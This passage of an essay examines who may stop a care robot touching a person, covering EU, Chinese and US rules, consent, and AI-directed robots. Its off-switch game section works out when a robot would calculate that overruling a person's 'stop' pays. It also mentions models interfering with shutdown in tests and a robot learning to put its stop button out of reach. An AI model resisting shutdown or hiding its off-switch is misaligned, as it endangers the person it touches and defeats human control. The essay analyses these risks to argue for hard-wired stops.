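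The function must allow these actions only when the protective devices are working and the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras. This restriction is sensible for starting a robot, but read literally, it also applies to stopping one, so a supervisor relying on a camera could not send a stop command if the camera failed. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by making the robot stop automatically when it loses the connection or the picture.

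The supervisor must also have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, which raises the privacy problem described earlier if the robot is washing someone. The supervision rules do not give the person being washed their own way to stop the robot.

Other rules restrict the robot's software. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. This comes close to stop authority, because the software may not override the command. But the Regulation does not specify what counts as a command, so a robot that fails to recognise a mumbled "stop" may not have broken this rule. Where relevant, manufacturers must also adapt a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example by speaking, gesturing or moving. A robot that carries on after someone says "stop" would probably not meet this requirement.

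Self-evolving machines have three further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
- They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct them so that they stay safe.

The records exist only so that manufacturers can prove compliance when an authority asks. A person injured by a robot after saying "stop" cannot use this provision to demand the records. The Regulation also does not specify who must be able to correct the machine.

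The EU lists self-evolving safety functions based on machine learning among the products subject to its strictest assessment procedures. Article 3 defines 38 terms but not "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rules cover a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. That could determine whether an independent body has to assess software like Long and colleagues', which chooses between an upright stop and a damped fall.

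### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions a stop button, but gives it to the people overseeing the system rather than the person the robot is touching. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

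The Act requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In a care home, this will usually mean a member of staff. The home could also give a resident a way to stop the robot, but Article 14 does not require it to. Someone who buys a robot for private use at home is not a deployer under the Act, so there may be nobody responsible for assigning oversight.

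Article 14 does not apply to any robot yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The requirements for separately listed uses, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027. The EU also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 14 has no direct effect, so the article will not apply directly to robots that are high-risk only because they are machinery.

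The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks, machinery makers should not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, so high-risk medical robots should have to comply with Article 14 from August 2028, unless the Commission decides that medical device law already offers equivalent protection.

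Not all AI in a robot will count as high-risk. Under the amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that only adds convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that decides how to lift a person would clearly count as a safety component. But AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the law also requires a third party to assess the product. Software that could hurt someone might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules because the manufacturer is allowed to assess its own robot.

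The Commission could use the new machinery requirements to ensure that both the overseer and the person a robot is touching can stop it. It does not have to, because its task is to match the protection in the AI Act, which also does not require that the person being touched have a way to stop the robot.

### China's plan for humanoid robots

China's planned ethics standard for humanoids would require the user's confirmation before intimate contact begins. According to 周 and 张, it would also require a one-click control for turning off the robot's emotional mode. These requirements may still change, because the industry ministry's consultation, open from 3 to 9 December 2026, concerns only the plan to create the standard.

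Turning off the emotional mode addresses a different danger from an emergency stop. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, quotes the ministry's concern that "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds" threatens dignity. Turning the mode off might end an affectionate conversation, but there is no reason to assume it would stop the robot's arm.

周 and 张 do not mention a physical stop among the planned requirements or explain who counts as the "user". In a care home, the user might be a staff member who sets the robot's task and could then confirm contact on the resident's behalf. A rule requiring confirmation from the person about to be touched would avoid this.

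The planned standard on mechanical safety could still make a physical stop compulsory. China has already adopted ISO 13482 and ISO 13850 as national standards, but both carry the prefix GB/T, which means they are recommended, not compulsory.

Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes separate guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November. They call for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations when necessary. This comes closer to describing a stop, but Xinhua reports no rule on who must be able to intervene.

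### Employees, patients and customers in the United States

American law relies more on lawsuits after an injury and on voluntary standards, such as the American edition of ISO 10218. There are no federal workplace rules specific to robots, but employers have a "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that a remedy exists.

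An employer who left a powerful robot without an emergency stop could therefore be in breach of the general duty. The duty is less useful to a worker whom a force-limited arm has pinned painfully but with little risk of serious injury. It also covers only employees, so if a lifting robot in a nursing home traps a nurse and a patient, the duty protects only the nurse.

Patients have to rely mainly on medical device law. The Food and Drug Administration's rule on powered leg exoskeletons requires a training programme after which the clinician, the user and a companion can use all the device's safety features. The training therefore covers the person wearing the robot, but the rule does not expressly require a stop button.

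The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a hazardous home robot that is not a medical device. An injured owner can also sue the manufacturer and argue that a safer design was feasible, such as one with a stop within reach. But the owner has to show that the missing stop caused the harm, which would be difficult after a sudden blow because nobody could have pressed the button in time. The case is much stronger if the robot kept pressing on the owner's chest for ten minutes.

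### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must have a stop | Is the person in contact named? | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, emergency stop | Nobody in particular, but the machine must have one | No | Machines where it would not reduce risk, portable hand-held or hand-guided machines, and travelling |
| EU Machinery Regulation, lifting people | The person being lifted, who controls the movement | Yes | Cases where safety requires another solution |
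| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | The remote supervisor | No | Applies only "where relevant" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people assigned to oversee the system | No | Does not apply directly to machinery, and to medical robots only from August 2028 |
| China's planned ethics standard | No physical stop announced | Yes, if they are the "user" who confirms contact | Requirements not final |
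| US general duty on employers | Nobody in particular | Only as an employee | Patients and customers |
| US rule on powered leg exoskeletons | Nobody in particular, but the user must learn the safety features | Yes | Other kinds of robot |

### Withdrawing consent during contact

Machinery law treats contact as a possible hazard, not as something a person permits or refuses. A robot could gently brush the hair of someone who has said no and still meet every limit on force. The Machinery Regulation comes closest to dealing with consent in its requirement that manufacturers address psychological stress from interacting with a machine.

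The rules on consent come from medical and personal injury law. The Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which binds the countries that have ratified it, lets patients withdraw consent to a medical intervention at any time. Its explanatory report adds that a doctor does not always have to stop mid-operation, because stopping could seriously endanger the patient.

An American court reached a similar position in *Mims v. Boland* (1964), a Georgia case about a patient who objected during an X-ray examination. To withdraw consent, the patient had to make the objection unmistakable, and stopping had to be medically feasible without harming the patient.

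By the same reasoning, a person can withdraw consent while a robot is touching them, but the robot may need a moment to end the contact safely. If someone in a sling says "stop", halting at once could leave them hanging or make them fall, so the carer should take the quickest safe way out, which might be lowering them back onto the bed. The exception would not cover finishing the transfer for convenience.

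The Georgia court also expected the objection to come from a clear and rational mind. A resident with dementia who pushes a washing robot away might fail that test. But that resident may never have been able to give valid consent either, so the carer cannot simply treat an earlier "yes" as permission to continue.

It can also be hard to establish who is responsible. In American law, battery normally requires a person who intends the contact. A carer or remote operator who hears the refusal and lets the robot continue might be liable. If the robot is working alone, perhaps nobody heard the refusal, and the person being touched may have to sue the manufacturer over the design. To end the contact, that person needs a working control as well as the right to withdraw consent.

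China's planned confirmation rule could have the same weakness if a robot is allowed to treat one "yes" as lasting until the end of the task. The EU's data protection law is a useful model because it requires that withdrawing consent to the use of personal data be as easy as giving it. If a robot accepts a nod or a spoken "yes" before it touches someone, an equally simple signal should be enough to stop it.

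## Stop authority over robots directed by AI agents

A person in contact with a robot can say "stop", but if an AI model directs the robot, the word may have to pass through the same model that is moving the arm. The model can misread the word or weigh it against an instruction to finish the task, so whether the person can halt the robot depends on where the stop command enters the system.

An embodied AI agent is an AI model that chooses and directs the actions of a physical robot. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains that many humanoids divide this work between two models. A planning model breaks the task into steps, such as wetting a sponge and then washing the left shoulder. A motion model turns each step into low-level commands for the robot's joints. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026,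 is a series of such models. The company says it can handle chores with hundreds of steps and have several robots work on one task.

Suppose a robot like this is washing a woman's back at home. She can try to stop it through a circuit beneath both models, through a conventional safety controller, or by saying "stop" and relying on the planning model to recognize the command.

### A circuit beneath the model

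An emergency stop on a fixed robot arm can cut motor power regardless of the commands the AI models send. It works even if the plan is bad, a word was misheard or a model has been hacked, because software cannot close contactors that a separate circuit is holding open.

The woman still has to reach the button, and the halt itself must not hurt her. When an AI agent directs the robot, the circuit stops the motors but not the plan. The planning model may be unable to distinguish a press from a jammed joint, because in both cases the sponge fails to reach the shoulder. It may send the same command again as soon as someone resets the button. If it directs several robots, it may send another one to finish the wash. The stop should therefore cancel the task as well as the movement on every robot involved, and a person should have to start the task again from the beginning.

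Some robots have no such circuit. In the humanoid test cell that Ding and colleagues built, the lowest-level stop is a request to the robot's own software.

### A safety controller beside the model

A safety controller applies fixed rules to a few simple inputs. After a stop in the humanoid cell, for example, it prevents movement until an operator has cleared the light curtain or released the button, and has also acknowledged the stop on a panel. It needs no information about the robot's task, which is largely why engineers can calculate how often the controller will fail.

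For the same reason, it cannot detect that a person objects to a wash that is slow and gentle.

Ding and colleagues also gave their robot a laser scanner that halts it near obstacles, but they left this stop out of their safety case. They had not established how reliable it was or whether it worked independently of the rest of the system. Stops that an AI model triggers should also be left out of safety cases for now. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company also warns that it has not tested its models on every make of robot.

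A stop based on distance would be little use to the woman anyway, because the robot has to touch her to wash her.

### A "stop" that the model has to understand

If she says "stop" instead, a good deal has to go right:

1. A microphone has to pick up the word over the running water.
2. Speech recognition has to identify it.
3. The planning model has to work out whether she is talking to the robot, and what she wants to end.
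4. The planning model has to send a halt to the motion model.
5. The motion model has to act on the halt before it finishes its current movement.

Conventional machines do not have the third step. She might be talking to the dog. She might say "stop that" because the water is too cold, in which case the robot could reasonably turn off the tap and carry on with the sponge. But if she meant the sponge, the robot is still touching her against her will, even though its guess was reasonable. A talking robot could also answer that it has nearly finished, and a tired or polite person might let it continue.

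A spoken stop takes time to work, and Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots have to reason at the real-time speed of the physical world. Suppose the woman takes 0.4 seconds to say the word and the models take another 0.5 seconds to respond. A sponge moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 9 centimetres in that time, plus the arm's braking distance. That delay is acceptable if she wants to end a wash, but it is too long to prevent the arm from hitting her.

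A fairly simple way to make the spoken stop more dependable is to add a small separate program that listens only for "stop" and a few similar words, and sends them straight to the safety controller without going through the planning model. It would also halt the robot when somebody on television said "stop", but a needless pause during a wash does little harm if the pause itself is safe.

The planning model would still be useful for detecting what the small program misses, such as a person gasping, flinching or saying "not there, please". It may also detect danger early. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model identifies the risk in a scene as electric shock and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds, which a light curtain could not do. The model should be allowed to trigger additional stops but never to cancel one.

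### How to test whether a robot heeds "stop"

Google DeepMind introduced the safety benchmark ASIMOV-Agentic alongside Gemini Robotics 2. It measures, among other things, whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These abilities are valuable, but they are different from obeying a stop. A model that asks for help whenever it is uncertain could still continue over a person's objection when it is confident.

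A direct test would have people say "stop" during a movement, with water running, with a mouthful of toothpaste, in a whisper, and while somebody else tells the robot to continue. It would record how many requests the robot missed, how far it moved after each request, and whether it later resumed without permission.

If a robot obeys 30 out of 30 stop requests, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 successes in a row.

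Even a robot that missed only one request to stop in 1,000 would be unreliable by the standards of machine safety. If a user has reason to say "stop" once in every ten hours of contact, the robot would fail 100 times per million hours. Performance level c, the default for an industrial emergency stop, allows fewer than three dangerous failures in that time. The comparison is rough, because performance levels do not count misheard words and a person can repeat the request. But repeating it helps less if the cause of the failure persists, since running water that drowned out the first "stop" will probably drown out the next.

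### The off-switch game

A robot might also understand the word and continue anyway, because its software calculates that continuing is better. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed when a robot would do this. The robot in their model can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to allow it. It is uncertain how much the person values the action. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by letting them decide, and it does better whenever they might prevent a mistake.

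Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. For the robot washing the woman, +10 might stand for a comfortable wash and −30 for one that hurts her.

- Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the judge allows every good action and blocks every bad one.

Now suppose the judge is wrong at a rate e, whichever kind of action it is. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

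8 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 8 − 14e

Deferring has a higher expected payoff than the 2 from acting only if e, the person's error rate, is below 3/7, or about 43%. A robot that works this way should defer to someone who is wrong 40% of the time but overrule someone who is wrong half the time.

The kind of mistake also matters. If the woman always objects to a bad wash but sometimes objects to a good one, deferring to her is better than acting as long as she blocks fewer than three-quarters of the good washes. The case for deferring to a very cautious person is therefore stronger than the 3/7 suggests.

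The calculation leaves much less room for human error when the robot is confident. If the robot's software puts the chance of a good wash at 0.99 instead of 0.8, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the robot should overrule anyone who is wrong more than about 3% of the time. An overconfident model is enough to cause this change, even if the woman and the wash are the same as before.

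The game also lets the person decide before the robot acts. During contact, though, the woman might not object until the sponge has begun to hurt. If all the harm comes before she can object, even perfect judgement on her part prevents none of it, and deferring is worth 2, the same as acting.

### Why a hard-wired stop should not depend on this calculation

The robot's own software estimates how likely the wash is to go well and how often the woman is wrong. If it mistakes a wound for dirt, it will assign a high value to scrubbing and a low value to her judgement, so the calculation is least reliable when she most needs the robot to stop.

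It also treats a refusal purely as evidence about what is good for her. Someone who is wrong about whether a wash would do them good is still entitled to refuse to let a machine wash them. People with dementia would fare worst, because the software is most likely to put their error rate above 3/7.

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to override every other function at all times, which rules out a stop that works only when the robot estimates that stopping is best. AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, so it would be unwise to rely on a model's willingness to stop. With a hard-wired stop, the robot cannot refuse, so it no longer matters whether it sees value in deferring.

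The calculation can still be useful for milder decisions, such as whether to ask before washing a sore-looking patch of skin. But its logic can also undermine the button, because a robot whose software predicts that needless stops will lower its score could learn to put the button on a shelf while tidying, or to stand where the woman cannot reach it. Designers should therefore fix the button to her chair or wrist, exclude it from the objects the robot may move, and never penalize the robot for a stop in training.

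### When the caregiver says continue

Now the woman says "stop", her caregiver says "continue", and her son, who owns the robot, is at work. The off-switch game can be extended to two people judging whether the robot should continue, with an uncomfortable result.

Suppose the woman and the caregiver are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other. If either of them can stop the robot, a good wash goes ahead 81% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time:

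8 × 0.81 − 6 × 0.01 = 6.42

If the robot stops only when both of them object, a good wash goes ahead 99% of the time and a bad one 19% of the time:

8 × 0.99 − 6 × 0.19 = 6.78

On these figures, the robot should ignore a lone objection, but that depends on the value assigned to a bad wash. If a bad wash is worth −50 instead of −30, letting either person stop the robot scores higher, at 6.38 against 6.02. The two arrangements score the same at −40, whatever error rate the two people share, as long as it is below one half.

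The result therefore depends on whether a bad wash is worth more or less than −40, and the woman, the caregiver and the son could each choose a different number. This problem doesn't arise in the original game because it has only one person, whose preferences define what counts as good. With three people, somebody has to decide whose preferences count before the robot can do the calculation.

The caregiver may know better than the woman whether her skin is infected, but the woman knows whether it hurts, and her not wanting to be washed is a large part of what would make the wash bad. Averaging their opinions misses this because it treats them as two measurements of the same thing.

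### What companies mean by an authorised person

In an October 2026 essay, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an emergency brake on AI models. He proposed that an "authorized person" should be able to pause a model or switch it off at any time, even halfway through a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

Nadella was writing about models inside companies, where the restriction makes sense. A visitor who could halt the model that pays a firm's suppliers might do a lot of damage, and usually has nothing at stake in the payments. The woman in the bathroom has more at stake than anyone with permissions in the system, even though she may have none herself.

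In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that the controls on a model have to sit outside it, and cites a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A hard-wired stop is a strict version of this. Nadella also argues that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work, which counts against letting one planning model both direct a robot that is washing someone and be the only thing that decides when to end the wash.

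However, shutting down a robot's planning model in the middle of a wash may not stop the robot immediately, because the motion model may still carry out the last step it received. On a humanoid, shutting down every model at once could make the robot fall. The design of an emergency brake for an embodied agent therefore has to specify what the body does as well as what happens to the software.

Microsoft has also drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its MAI models and opened it for consultation on 14 September 2026. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes a chain of command in which the code ranks first, the policies of "operators" second and users' preferences third. Operators here are the organisations and individuals that build products on the models, not the people who operate a machine.

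Under the draft, models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and once it is met, a model may not continue or restart without renewed authorisation. A model must also fail at its task rather than meaningfully violate the code, so an unfinished wash would not justify ignoring a stop.

It is less clear whose stop counts. If a care robot ran on one of these models, the company that built the robot would be the operator, the user might be the caregiver who set the task, and the woman being washed might be neither. The ban on resisting interruption could well cover her "stop" if the model treated it as an interruption. But if the model treated it as a preference, a company policy that only staff may interrupt a wash would outrank it.

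Another clause could unintentionally weaken her ability to stop the robot. According to Hennis, the output of software tools, the content of files and web pages, and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. But if the robot's speech recognition runs as a separate tool, her "stop" may reach the model as tool output and so carry no authority. The clause makes sense for instructions that start or change a task, but an instruction to stop touching someone should need no authority.

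Microsoft does not yet use the draft to train its models and plans a revised version toward the end of the year, so it could still add a rule for people in contact with a robot.

### Three rules for who may stop

Any such rule must account for malicious stops, confused people, urgent care and stops that cause harm. The table compares three candidate rules in the case of the woman, her caregiver and her absent son.

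| | Only authorised people may stop | The person in contact always may | Anyone may stop, but only authorised people may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious stops** | Keeps strangers out, but does not restrain a cruel caregiver | A stranger would first have to get into contact with the robot | A prankster can leave her wet and cold until someone restarts the robot |
| **Confusion** | The caregiver can dismiss a real objection as confusion | Any objection ends the robot's wash | The same, and a confused visitor can end it too |
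| **Urgent care** | The caregiver's decision stands | The caregiver has to finish by hand | The robot pauses, and the caregiver can restart it |
| **Halts that cause harm** | Trained people are less likely to press at a bad moment | She may press at a bad moment | People who know nothing about the robot may press at a bad moment |

Allowing only authorised people to stop the robot fails in the ordinary case, although it looks quite good in the table. If the woman says "stop" and the caregiver says "continue", the robot continues. If her son has authorised nobody but himself, even the caregiver cannot stop it. The rule does not protect her from the people who are usually with her in the bathroom, though it does protect her from strangers, who are rarely there.

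In urgent care, the rule makes a serious difference only when the robot is doing something that the people in the room cannot do themselves, such as lifting a heavy person out of a bath. If she has spilled drain cleaner on her arm and, in pain and panic, tells the robot to stop rinsing it, she still needs the water. But the caregiver can pick up the shower head and continue after a few seconds. When nobody can take over, a person should still be the one to make the exception, by holding down a control for the whole movement. If the robot's software could declare an emergency, it could override her "stop" by mistake.

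Giving the stop only to the person in contact with the robot works in the ordinary case but is too narrow. If the woman faints, the caregiver needs to be able to stop the robot. So does a neighbour who hears shouting and finds her alone with it. The robot would also have to work out who is in contact with it before it obeyed, so the stop would again depend on a model's interpretation.

If anyone in the room can stop the robot, the stop does not have to check who pressed it. Red emergency stop buttons already work this way. This should not extend to people outside the room, because if any phone on the internet could send a stop, an attacker could halt thousands of care robots at once, including some that were holding people up. Remote stops therefore need authorisation.

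Nadella's principle that every meaningful model action should leave tamper-proof evidence would help with malicious stops too. A record of the time of each stop and the control used would show whether someone keeps interrupting the robot for fun. It would also show whether the robot missed three spoken requests before the woman found the button. The record should not need to include video when the person is in a bathroom.

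None of the rules makes it safe for the robot to halt when halting would cause harm. If the robot is holding the woman upright on a wet floor, it should respond to a stop request by ending the washing and continuing to support her, no matter who made the request.

The open rule does not protect the woman if the caregiver, who is authorised to restart the robot, does so straight after she says "stop". She is then washed against her will, just as she would be if only the caregiver could stop the robot. The caregiver should therefore be able to restart it for other work, such as cleaning the bath, but not to make it touch her again while she still objects. If she is unable to make the decision herself, whoever is legally entitled to make it for her must do so. The robot's software should not judge whether she is able to decide.

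She should also be able to restart the wash herself, so that a needless stop does not leave her sitting in cooling water until her son comes home.
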